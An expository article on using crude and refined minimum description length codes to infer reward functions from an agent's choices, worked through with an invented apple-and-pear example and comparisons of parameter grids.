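# Crude and Refined Minimum Description Length for Coding Reward Parameters

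## What is encoded when behaviour is explained by a reward function

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method for choosing between explanations of data. The best explanation is the one that lets a sender write the shortest message, in bits, from which a receiver can recover the data exactly. Statisticians use the principle mostly to decide how many parameters a model should have. It can also be applied to a record of what an agent (a person, an animal, a program) did, to infer what the agent was pursuing. Machine learning and economics both study this problem, and the answer is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or to each action. An MDL criterion attributes to the agent the reward function that gives the shortest total encoding of its behaviour.

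Most reward functions contain adjustable numbers, such as how much better an apple is than a pear. Crude MDL encodes these reward parameters to a chosen number of digits and then encodes the actions. Refined MDL encodes the actions with a single code based on a whole class of reward functions, so the parameters are never encoded separately. The two methods can select different rewards for the same record of behaviour.

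### The reward that fits everything

In machine learning, inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Both use the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, probabilities p(s′|s, a) for the next state, and a discount factor β below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the process means finding the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Inference starts from observed actions and works back to a reward.

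Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct a reward function that works for any deterministic policy. It gives 1 to the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so an agent that maximises it behaves exactly as the observed agent did. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises some utility function. For behaviour that varies from one occasion to the next, Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, and a standard model of noisy choice then reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, point out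 that even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the usual optimality conditions for any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other.

Fitting the behaviour is therefore not enough to justify attributing a reward function. The copying reward is consistent with the data, but stating it requires restating the behaviour, so nothing is gained by talking about reward. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a contrasting example from the game of go. A mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, a go-playing program, is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at go takes very few words to state. Attributing that goal is useful because it shortens the description. An MDL criterion counts the bits needed to encode the reward and the bits needed to encode the actions that the reward leaves unexplained.

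### Code lengths as probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to each possible message. The receiver gets the codewords in one stream with no separators, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code. For example, a prefix code for three fruits could use 0 for apple, 10 for pear and 11 for plum. If plum were 01 instead, a receiver who read 0 could not tell whether it meant apple or was the start of plum.

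Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality states how scarce. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1,$$

and for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality there is a prefix code with those lengths. The fruit code has lengths 1, 2 and 2, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so it has used up the whole budget. Nobody can shorten one codeword without lengthening another.

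A set of non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1 looks like a probability distribution, and Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds the whole subject on this likeness. Each probability distribution P corresponds to a code with lengths

$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x),$$

and each code corresponds to a distribution, possibly one whose probabilities add up to less than 1. An outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. An outcome of probability 0 takes infinitely many, which is to say that the code has no word for it. Real codewords have whole lengths, but rounding adds at most one bit to an entire message, and MDL authors ignore it and allow lengths such as 94.27 bits. They never build the codes. Only the lengths matter.

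These lengths are informative only if the sender and the receiver agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald remarks, the sender could give the observed sequence the codeword "1" and claim a perfect compression. If the code is fixed in advance and the data come from tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the code saves more than $k$ bits is smaller than $2^{-k}$, so large savings by luck are rare.

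Applied to rewards, the message has two parts. The sender first states a reward function R and then states the actions in a code that R makes efficient:

$$L(R) + L(\text{actions} \mid R).$$

As with any other code length, L(R) is minus the base-2 logarithm of R's prior weight, provided the weights on the candidate rewards sum to at most 1. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues give four possible goals equal weight, so naming a goal takes 2 bits.

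Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two options, and the reward function may differ from one occasion to the next. The copying reward assigns 1 to whichever option the agent took on each occasion. Stating it in the obvious way takes one bit per occasion, or 100 bits in all, and the actions then need no further bits. The sum is therefore 100 bits, the same as writing out the actions directly with no reward, so the copying reward explains nothing, even though it fits the actions perfectly.

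This arithmetic depends on the language in which the sender states rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann raise a serious objection here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They also leave open the planner, their word for whatever turns a reward into behaviour. A short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that produce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also compute the copying reward from the policy. The copying reward, paired with a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, is therefore among the simplest pairs. So is a pair whose planner outputs the policy whatever the reward. If a reasonable reward R produces the policy with some planner, then −R produces it with the reversed planner at about the same complexity.

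Fixing the planner in advance rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the reversed one. It does not rule out the copying reward in a general-purpose programming language, because a program can state a short, sensible reward, work out the policy that follows from it, and print the copying reward for that policy, all for a constant number of extra bits. (This last step extends their argument and isn't one of their theorems.) The copying reward takes many more bits to encode in a less expressive language. Grünwald recommends such a language for other reasons: nobody can compute the shortest program for given data, and on small data sets the selected hypothesis may depend on details of the programming language.

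The less expressive language used for rewards is a reward class, a set of reward functions that have the same form and differ only in their parameters, θ. A class with a separate entry for each occasion can express a reward that copies 100 separate choices, using the code length of 100 entries, but a class with one constant preference for apples over pears can't express it. The attribution therefore depends on which classes the analyst listed, and the analyst can't tell from any code length that the list was a poor one.

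### From a reward to a code for actions

A reward function is not yet a probability distribution over actions, and without a distribution there is no code. The missing link is a choice rule, the assumption that turns a reward function into probabilities of actions. (A choice rule does the work of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, except that its output may be random.) The construction begins with the environment, which the analyst takes as known. From the reward and the transition probabilities the analyst computes the value of each action,

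$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from state s′ onwards. An action can therefore have a high value although it earns nothing now, because of where it leads. Next the choice rule converts the values in each state into probabilities π(a|s). Each observed action then costs minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability in the state where the agent took it, and the sum of these costs is L(actions | R).

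Orseau and colleagues carry this out in a small grid world, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right and coloured balloons mark four possible goals. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Their choice rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the highest-value actions, and with probability ε it takes one of the others, choosing uniformly within each group. Suppose ε is fixed at 0.1, the triangle makes ten moves, and at each step only one move is best for the red balloon. If nine of the ten moves are the best ones, each of the nine takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the other move takes −log₂(0.1/3), or about 4.91 bits. The actions take 6.27 bits in total, and naming the red balloon among four goals adds 2, giving 8.27 bits. Listing ten moves at 2 bits each would take 20 bits.

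The rival explanation in *Agents and Devices* is a device, a table that gives a move for each combination of the cell ahead and the last action. There are 24 such combinations, so stating one table would take 48 bits, more than stating the ten moves themselves. Orseau and colleagues instead average over all possible tables, which takes considerably fewer bits and is a refined code.

The message does not encode the states in any of these cases, because the bits for them would be the same for every reward function and could not change the ranking. Qiao and Beling write the probability of a whole trajectory as the product of the probability of each action given the state and the probability of each new state given the previous state and action. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which only the terms for actions depend on the reward. Rawat and Rust make the corresponding distinction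 between a full likelihood and a partial likelihood that contains only the actions.

The transition probabilities can be left out of the code only if the environment is known or the analyst estimates it separately. They also enter through the action values, where they represent what the agent believes will happen. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. Without it, the beliefs are part of the hypothesis and must be encoded too. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that instead takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game) and infers the servers' beliefs about how each serve affects the chance of winning.

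### Why the choice rule must allow mistakes

The most obvious choice rule is perfect rationality, under which the agent always takes an action of highest value. Qiao and Beling use it in their model of a fully observed decision maker, where the likelihood of an observed action is 1 if the action is optimal under the reward and 0 otherwise. When this rule is used as a code, a single suboptimal action gets an infinitely long codeword because its probability is 0. The whole record is then impossible under that reward, even if every other action fits it.

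Ties cause a second difficulty, which is less often noticed. Under the zero reward every action is optimal, so a likelihood of this form gives each action probability 1. With two actions the probabilities then sum to 2, and the Kraft inequality rules out any such code. Exact ties matter little for Qiao and Beling, who put a Gaussian prior over rewards. They do matter when counting bits, because the zero reward would encode every possible record in 0 bits and win every comparison. Sharing the probability equally among tied actions, as Orseau and colleagues do, fixes this. Encoding the actions under the zero reward then takes exactly as many bits as listing them.

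Rawat and Rust call the first problem statistical degeneracy: people in the same observed state make different choices, and a deterministic policy cannot account for that. The usual repair is the softmax rule,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards zero the rule approaches perfect rationality, and as σ grows it approaches choice at random. For any positive σ every action has positive probability, so every record has a finite length. Economists and machine learning researchers arrive at the formula by different routes. In the economists' version the agent does choose the best action every time, but its reward includes passing influences that the observer can't see. In the other version the agent has a direct taste for randomness, which enters the reward as a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread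 out the action probabilities are). The code lengths are the same either way.

The ε-greedy rule also avoids the infinite length, provided ε is above zero. It encodes every suboptimal action with the same number of bits, however much value the action gives up, so it uses only the order of the action values. Softmax uses more bits for actions that give up more value, so the size of a reward difference also matters. Both rules treat human errors as random. Armstrong and Mindermann object that these errors are systematic, so an analyst who assumes mere noise will read a repeated mistake as a preference.

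### One hundred choices between an apple and a pear

A data set small enough to check by hand will serve for comparing the codes. Someone offers an agent an apple and a pear 100 times. The agent takes the apple 64 times and the pear 36 times. Nothing else changes between offers, and no choice affects later ones, so there is a single state and the action values differ only by the immediate reward. (The data are invented.)

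Let θ be the reward of the apple minus the reward of the pear. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes no prediction, and rescaling the rewards together with σ changes none either, so one can set σ to 1 and work with this single parameter. The softmax rule becomes

$$P(\text{apple}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The record's length is then 64 times the code length for an apple plus 36 times the code length for a pear. The order of the choices does not affect this total, although the message does convey the order.

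| θ | P(apple) | bits per apple | bits per pear | bits for all 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.684 | 1.405 | 94.36 |
| 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.644 | 1.474 | 94.27 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.452 | 1.895 | 97.13 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.183 | 3.069 | 122.19 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.026 | 5.797 | 210.37 |

At θ = 0 the agent is indifferent, and the code uses one bit per choice. The code is shortest at θ = ln(64/36), about 0.575, where the predicted frequency of apples equals the observed one. Larger values shorten the code for each apple slightly but lengthen the code for each pear by much more. By θ = 2 the total code is longer than under indifference, even though the reward correctly ranks apples above pears, and for large θ each further unit adds about 52 bits. As θ goes to infinity, the agent becomes perfectly rational and always chooses apples, so pears have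 no codeword.

Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.36, a reward that only ranks the apple first gives the same 94.27 bits. The number fitted to the data is now in the choice rule instead of the reward, but it must still be encoded. A reward of −0.575 with a choice rule that favours the lower reward also gives 94.27 bits, which is an example of the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Only fixing the choice rule beforehand excludes this reward.

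Indifference has no parameter to state, so encoding the choices under it takes 100 bits in total. The best-fitting preference, θ = 0.575, saves 5.73 bits, but only if the receiver already knows θ. If someone had proposed this value before the first offer, the saving would be real, and an agent who tossed a fair coin at each offer would have had at most about a 1 in 53 chance of producing a saving that large. But the value came from the data, so the sender has to state it too. The two-part code therefore attributes a preference for apples to the agent only if stating θ takes fewer than 5.73 bits. A real number written out in full needs infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round θ, and the attribution depends on how many bits should be used to state it.

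### How the codes came about

Measuring the code length of parameters in bits predates any application to rewards. Grünwald traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov's work on program length in the 1960s. Chris Wallace and David Boulton began a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968. The MDL principle comes from the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model and its parameters, and proposed estimating both by minimizing that number. His 1978 and 1983 papers used two-part codes and already included a rule for designing the code for hypotheses to keep the total length short in the worst case, but applying the rule meant dividing the parameter space into cells, which is cumbersome and not always feasible.

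Between 1984 and 1987 Rissanen found ways to avoid the cutting. His *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984) connected codes for whole classes of models with prediction and brought in sequential codes, which encode each observation using a prediction from the earlier ones. By 1987 he was also using mixture codes, which average the probabilities of all members of a class. In the same years, in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, he defined stochastic complexity as the fewest binary digits that can encode the data using a given class. The definition became fully precise only in 1996, when he tied it to normalized maximum likelihood (NML), Yuri Shtarkov's code, which minimizes the worst-case loss against the best-fitting member of the class. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) then showed that NML, mixture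 and predictive codes all reach the stochastic complexity up to terms that vanish as the data grow. Those terms can still matter when there are 100 choices and the margin is 5.73 bits.

The terms "crude" and "refined" are Grünwald's. He introduced "crude" in the tutorial for teaching purposes, noting that it isn't standard, and later organized his textbook *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) around both terms. In the same note, he adds that Rissanen's and Andrew Barron's early theoretical papers did have principles for encoding hypotheses. Strictly, then, "crude" describes early practical applications, including one of Grünwald's own from 1996, that encoded the hypothesis with whatever code seemed reasonable at the time.

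## Stating reward parameters to a chosen precision

A preference for apples saves 5.73 bits, but this is a net saving only if stating θ takes fewer bits than that. The sender rounds θ to a value on a list. The list is part of the code, so both sides agree on it before the first offer.

Suppose they agree on a range from −4 to 4 and a spacing δ of 0.5. This divides the range into 16 intervals, and the midpoint of each interval stands for all of it: −3.75, −3.25 and so on up to 3.75. They number these values from 0 to 15, so four binary digits name any one of them. After the 100 choices, the sender looks for the value that gives the record its shortest code. That value is 0.75, number 9 on the list. The sender writes 1001 and then encodes the choices with the matching probability of an apple, 0.679. The choices take 94.77 bits, which is 0.50 more than with the best-fitting θ of 0.575, and the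 whole message takes 98.77. (The message must also indicate whether it uses indifference or a preference. That takes one bit in either case and doesn't affect the comparison.)

### How fine the grid should be

Halving the spacing doubles the number of values, which adds one bit for each parameter in the reward. In exchange, the rounded θ lies closer to the best-fitting one, and the code for the choices gets shorter. To find the best compromise one needs to know how quickly the code length rises on either side of its minimum. Write θ̂ for the best-fitting value and n for the number of choices. Near θ̂ the code length is roughly a parabola:

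$$-\ln P(\text{data} \mid \theta) \approx -\ln P(\text{data} \mid \hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n I\, (\theta - \hat\theta)^2.$$

The natural logarithm gives lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. I is the Fisher information per choice, which measures how sharply the probability of a choice changes when θ moves slightly. For two fruits and the softmax rule, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an apple. At p = 0.64 this is 0.2304, so nI = 23.04. For rounding θ to 0.75, the approximation gives a loss of 0.51 bits, close to the actual loss of 0.50.

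If θ̂ is equally likely to lie anywhere within its interval, the squared rounding error averages δ²/12. The average rounding loss is then nIδ²/24 nats. Stating the value takes ln(range/δ) nats, which is a constant minus ln δ. The spacing should therefore minimise

$$\frac{nI\delta^2}{24} - \ln \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta = \sqrt{\frac{12}{nI}}.$$

*Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (Grünwald, Kontkanen and colleagues, 1998) goes through this derivation, which comes from a 1987 paper by Wallace and Freeman. At the best spacing, the loss is exactly half a nat, or about 0.72 bits, whatever n and I are. The best δ in the fruit example is also about 0.72, by coincidence. The table uses the range from −4 to 4 and the parabola at θ̂ = 0.575.

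| Spacing δ | Bits to state θ | Average rounding loss in bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.54 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 4.38 |
| 0.72 | 3.47 | 0.72 | 4.19 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.35 | 4.35 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.09 | 5.09 |
| 0.125 | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

One hundred choices thus justify stating about one rough digit of θ. The standard error of θ̂, which measures how much it would typically vary if the same agent chose again, is 1/√(nI), or 0.21, and the best spacing, δ, is about three and a half times that. Wallace and Dowe state the general principle in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* that the precision of a parameter should match the expected error in estimating it. Because δ shrinks only as 1/√n, each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many choices.

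### Coarser steps for larger rewards

The Fisher information p(1 − p) is greatest at indifference, where it is 0.25, and approaches zero as the agent becomes nearly deterministic. The more reliably an agent chooses one option, the less we can learn from its choices about how much more it values that option than the alternative. For 100 choices, the best spacing is 0.69 around θ = 0, 1.07 around θ = 2, 2.61 around θ = 4 and almost 7 around θ = 6. An agent with θ = 4 takes the apple 98.2% of the time, and an agent with θ = 6 takes it 99.8% of the time. A hundred offers will often fail to tell them apart, so giving them separate codewords is of little use.

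The same holds for softmax choices in sequential problems. There, I is 1/σ² times the variance, across the available actions and weighted by their choice probabilities, of the rate at which each action's value changes with θ. Suppose one option leads to a reward after ten further steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. A change in that reward moves the option's value only 0.35 times as much as the same change in an immediate reward would, so at the same choice probabilities, the best spacing for the delayed reward is 2.9 times as wide.

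So the best spacing δ depends on θ̂, which the receiver doesn't yet know. As Lanterman (2000) points out in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, sending δ along with θ would require a precision for δ, then a precision for that precision, and so on. Wallace and Freeman's solution relies on the minimum being broad. In the table, any spacing between 0.5 and 1 comes within 0.2 bits of the best. The sender therefore loses little by computing the spacing at each θ from the expected information there, without looking at the data. Both sides can then construct the same uneven grid in advance.

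On this grid the values lie close together where I is large and far apart where it is small. Their density at θ is 1/δ = √(nI/12), so their total number is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \sqrt{I(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

The integral is finite even over all rewards, however large, so there is no longer any need to choose a range. Since dp = p(1 − p) dθ, it becomes the integral of 1/√(p(1 − p)) from 0 to 1, which is π. For n = 100, the total is 9.07, or about nine values. Placing nine values at equal steps of this integral gives the following grid, where negative rewards mirror the positive ones.

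| θ | P(apple) | Apples out of 100 for which the sender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 42–58 |
| 0.71 | 0.671 | 59–75 |
| 1.53 | 0.821 | 76–88 |
| 2.63 | 0.933 | 89–97 |
| 4.87 | 0.992 | 98–100 |

These are roughly the rewards that 100 choices can distinguish. If an agent's θ is 0.71, about 93% of its records will contain between 59 and 75 apples, so the sender will usually pick the right entry. Adding a value halfway between two entries would help little, because one neighbour or the other already gives a good code for the records that value produces. The last row also covers an agent that takes the apple every time. Its best-fitting θ is infinite, but at θ = 4.87 its 100 choices take only 1.10 bits.

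Naming one of nine values takes 3.17 bits and rounding adds 0.72 on average, so stating the parameter adds about 3.9 bits to the 94.27 bits of the best fit, for a total near 98.2. The actual record takes slightly less, 97.75 bits, because 0.575 happens to lie close to 0.71. Both totals are below the 100 bits needed under indifference, so by crude MDL with this grid we infer that the agent prefers apples.

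This assumes that the code length changes smoothly with θ. Under the ε-greedy rule, it stays constant until the reward changes sign and then jumps, so I is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives an infinitely wide spacing. The sensible list then has two entries, "apple first" and "pear first", and the remaining question is how precisely to state ε. Wallace and Dowe describe the opposite failure, using data from a uniform distribution with a known width and an unknown centre. A value just outside the permitted interval is impossible, so the Fisher information does not exist, and the grid for the centre has to be as fine as the measurements. A perfectly rational choice rule can cause the same problem, since rounding θ slightly may make an observed choice impossible.

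### Rissanen's worst-case grid

The half-nat result is an average over possible rounding errors. According to Lanterman, Rissanen used the average in his 1978 paper, following Wallace and Boulton, but in 1983 he switched to minimising the largest possible loss. He did so because the maximum does not depend on any assumption about how rounding errors are distributed.

The largest error occurs at the edge of an interval, where θ̂ is δ/2 away from the stated value and the loss is nIδ²/8 nats. Minimising nIδ²/8 − ln δ gives δ = 2/√(nI). In the fruit example, δ is 0.42, which gives about 16 distinguishable values instead of nine. The loss at the edge is again half a nat.

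The parameter then takes 4.21 bits on average and 4.69 at worst, compared with 3.90 and 5.35 on the grid built for the average. That grid therefore uses 0.31 fewer bits on average but 0.66 more in the worst case.

### Several parameters

With k parameters the best spacing still shrinks as 1/√n along each of them, so the number of grid points grows as n^(k/2), and naming one takes (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. If the cells are boxes and the spacing minimises the average loss, the parameters cost

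$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + c, \qquad c \approx \log_2 \int \sqrt{|I(\theta)|}\, d\theta \;-\; 1.07\,k$$

bits in total, where I(θ) is now a k-by-k matrix and |I(θ)| is its determinant. The integral measures how many distinguishable rewards the class contains, apart from the effect of n. The 1.07 bits per parameter combine the 12 from the spacing formula with the half-nat rounding loss. For the fruit example the terms are 3.32 + 1.65 − 1.07, which gives the same 3.90 bits as before.

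The boxes have to be rotated relative to the parameter axes when the agent's choices determine some combinations of parameters more precisely than others. Suppose a reward has one parameter for speed and another for distance covered, and the agent's fast options are nearly always its long ones. The choices then determine the sum of the two parameters well but their difference badly, so a good box is short in the direction of the sum and long in the direction of the difference. Grünwald's textbook shows such a grid for two parameters, with each rectangle turned to match the local Fisher information matrix.

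Some cell shapes give shorter codes than boxes. Wallace and Freeman considered hexagons for two parameters, and in three dimensions the best regular lattice has truncated octahedra as cells. Based on the lattice constants that Lanterman lists, the saving over boxes is 0.06 bits for two parameters and about 4.1 bits for 24, so the shape hardly matters for a reward with only a few parameters.

The term (k/2) log₂ n is also the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Schwarz derived it without using codes. He averaged the probability of the data over all parameter values, approximated that average around the values that make the data most probable, and kept only the terms that grow with n. BIC therefore omits c, which lowers the total in the fruit example from 98.17 bits to 97.59.

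With enough data, omitting c is harmless, because if one reward class really predicts the choices better than another, its advantage grows in proportion to n while c stays fixed. But with 100 choices and a margin of a few bits, c can change which class scores better. For example, the class of rewards in which the apple is at least as good as the pear, θ ≥ 0, has the same number of parameters as the unrestricted class and fits the 64 apples equally well, so BIC gives the two classes the same score. The restricted class, however, contains only half as many distinguishable rewards, so its parameter takes one bit less to state.

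BIC also does not account for how often a parameter matters. If the agent could choose a plum on only ten of 100 occasions, the data contain about a tenth as much information about the plum's reward as BIC's n would imply. The sender can therefore state that reward in 1.66 fewer bits than one that affects every choice equally.

Keeping only part of the constant can make the penalty less accurate. David Draper proposed keeping a factor of 2π, which replaces n with n/2π. In the fruit example, this lowers the penalty to 2.00 bits, further from 3.90 than BIC's 3.32, because it keeps a negative term but omits the positive term that would have offset it. Lanterman reports that in the published discussion of Draper's proposal, each side gave examples in which its own version was more accurate.

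Sometimes the sender must also state which parameters the reward has. *Renormalized Normalized Maximum Likelihood and Three-Part Code Criteria For Learning Gaussian Networks* (Alipourfard and Gao, 2019) describes a crude code for networks of variables. It takes (k/2) ln n nats for the coefficients of a variable with k parents, and k ln m more to name those parents among m variables. The paper notes that this is essentially BIC plus a term for structure. The same code could name the features in a reward function. Naming three features from a list of 20 takes about 13.0 bits, more than the 10.0 bits of BIC's penalty for their three parameters at n = 100.

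### Coding every possible best fit

One way to avoid choosing a spacing is to give codewords only to the values that could turn out to fit best. This seems efficient, since a codeword for any other value would be wasted. Grünwald tries this on Markov chains, sources of 0s and 1s in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few. Each best-fitting probability is a ratio of two counts, and each count lies between 0 and n. The sender can therefore state the best fit exactly by sending one count per parameter, which takes log₂(n + 1) bits each.

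The code still uses about twice as many bits per parameter as it needs. The possible best fits lie about 1/n apart, but a spacing of about 1/√n would be enough, because finer differences can't be detected from the choices. Each parameter therefore takes log₂ n bits when ½ log₂ n plus a small constant would do. In the fruit example, there are 101 possible numbers of apples, so stating one takes 6.66 bits, more than the 5.73 bits that the preference saves. Stating a value from the nine-value grid takes 3.17 bits, plus a little for rounding.

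This code also contains waste that better spacing doesn't remove. Alipourfard and Gao observe that once the receiver knows the best-fitting coefficients, only data sets with that best fit are still possible, yet the rest of the message reserves codewords for all the others. A sender can shorten the message by dropping those codewords. Wallace and Dowe show that the trade-off behind the best spacing then disappears. Halving the spacing never lengthens the message and usually shortens it, so the finest grid gives the shortest message, but at that limit the stated value no longer works as an estimate of θ. The formula √(12/(nI)) for the best spacing is therefore right only for codes that keep the unused codewords.

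### A code for whole numbers of any size

When the Fisher information leaves infinitely many possible values, the sender needs either a bounded range for the parameter or a code that works without one. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, divides the rounded parameter by its precision to get a whole number, then encodes that number with a code that covers all whole numbers.

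Writing the number m in binary takes about log₂ m digits, but the receiver also has to know where the digits end. The sender can state how many there are, then how long that statement is, and so on until nothing is left to say. The resulting length is

$$\log_2 m + \log_2\log_2 m + \log_2\log_2\log_2 m + \dots + \log_2 2.865,$$

where the sum of repeated logarithms includes only positive terms. The constant makes the implied probabilities add up to 1. The number 1 takes 1.52 bits, 10 takes 7.36 and 1000 takes 17.32. Grünwald uses a simpler code of length 2 log₂ m + 1 in his Markov example. It is a little shorter for 1 but takes 20.93 bits for 1000.

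In the apples-and-pears example, the worst-case optimum at indifference is a fixed spacing of 0.4. The sender states θ = 0.4 as one multiple of the spacing, which takes 1.52 bits plus one bit for the sign. The choices take 94.79 bits, so the total is 97.31 bits, slightly less than with the nine-value grid. But the total is smaller only because the code gives small multiples shorter descriptions. Stating θ = 4, which is ten times the spacing, takes 8.36 bits including the sign, compared with 3.17 bits using the nine-value grid.

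The code treats rewards near zero as more probable, so its results depend on where zero is. Lanterman considers this code most natural when setting a parameter to zero gives a simpler model. That is the case here, since a reward of zero means indifference. With several parameters, Rissanen numbers the cells in a spiral outwards from the origin, so the results still depend on the choice of zero.

### Precision from a prior

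Minimum message length (MML) uses an explicit prior density h(θ) instead of a universal code. In Wallace and Freeman's 1987 version, the interval around a stated value has prior probability of about δh(θ), so stating the value takes −log₂ δh(θ) bits. The prior is nearly constant within an interval and doesn't affect the trade-off, so the best spacing is again √(12/(nI)). If h is proportional to √I, every interval has the same probability and the code is the same as for the list of nine values. The formula for the total length can also be used to choose a single θ, which isn't always the best-fitting one.

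The MML and MDL schools arrive at similar grids but disagree about what a grid is for. Grünwald and colleagues explain that MML minimises the expected length under a prior that represents someone's knowledge, whereas the aim in MDL is to find short codes for all data that some member of the class fits well, with priors used only as technical tools. In regular problems the numerical difference is small. Wallace and Dowe checked the MML code on 1000 yes-or-no trials with a uniform prior on the probability of success. It was on average 0.25 bits longer than a code that averages over all probabilities without stating one, and at most 1.65 bits longer for any number of successes.

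The prior can matter more than that. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the fruit preference adds 2.76 bits to the description length, including the average rounding loss. Increasing the standard deviation to 10 leaves the spacing unchanged but raises this to 5.84 bits, slightly more than the preference saves.

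## How the choice of code changes the selected reward

An analyst who doesn't calculate the best spacing will usually write θ in whatever format seems reasonable. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2018), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions*, object that crude MDL "suffers from arbitrary coding choices". We can see how much these choices matter by keeping the record fixed at 64 apples and 36 pears and changing only the list of values that the sender can state. Indifference takes 100 bits whichever list is used.

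| List of values for the preference | Value used | Bits to state it | Bits for the choices | Total | Fewest apples that show a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten probabilities, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.65 | 3.32 | 94.30 | 97.62 | 62 |
| Sixteen values of θ, ±0.5 to ±7.5 | θ = 0.5 | 4.00 | 94.36 | 98.36 | 62 |
| All 101 possible frequencies | 0.64 | 6.66 | 94.27 | 100.93 | 66 |
| Seventeen whole values of θ, −8 to 8 | θ = 1 | 4.09 | 97.13 | 101.22 | 65 |
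| A 32-bit number | 0.64 | 32.00 | 94.27 | 126.27 | 83 |

With the first two lists we infer a preference for apples, and with the other three we infer indifference. The last column gives the number of apples at which the inference changes. If we store θ as a 32-bit number, a common computer format for decimals, an agent could take 82 apples out of 100 and still count as indifferent.

### Which rewards each choice favours

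Encoding parameters more finely favours rewards that have no parameters. Replacing a list of 101 frequencies with a 32-bit number adds 25.34 bits and doesn't improve the fit. On this record, the best possible fit saves only 5.73 bits over indifference, so no list with more than 53 equally long codewords can beat indifference.

The two lists with steps of 1 in θ differ mainly in their offset. The first contains 0.5, which is close to the best fit of 0.575, while the nearest values on the second are 0 and 1. Switching from the first to the second adds 2.86 bits and reverses the inference, and only 0.09 of those bits come from the second list's seventeenth value. The offset favours rewards that happen to lie near an entry. A list that includes zero also wastes a codeword on indifference, which already has a shorter message. Finer spacing makes the offset matter less. Near the best fit, rounding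 can lose about 4.2 bits at a spacing of 1 but only about 1.0 at a spacing of 0.5.

A wider range of parameter values favours indifference. If the list of half-unit values extends to ±23.5, the preference still gives the shorter message. If it extends to ±24.5, there are 50 values, the total is 100.01 bits, and we infer indifference. The two additional values are useless in practice, since an agent with θ = 24.5 would take a pear about once in 44 billion offers. A narrow range lengthens the message for agents outside it. The message for an agent that always takes the apple is 10.72 bits long with the ten probabilities, which stop at 0.95, but 4.08 bits long with the sixteen values of θ.

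The choice of coordinates also affects the selected reward. If we replace the seventeen whole values of θ with seventeen equally spaced probabilities, again with indifference in the middle, the total drops from 101.22 bits to 98.51 and we infer a preference. Ten of the θ values describe agents that choose the same fruit at least 98% of the time, while none of the probabilities does. Equal steps in θ therefore favour nearly deterministic agents, and they give a shorter message for a record of 99 apples and one pear (12.27 bits against 13.44).

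An analyst could also state the reward as the odds of an apple, e^θ, using the sixteen values 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 15.5. Only 0.5 describes a preference for pears. A record with 90 apples then takes 50.92 bits, and a record with 90 pears takes 72.50.

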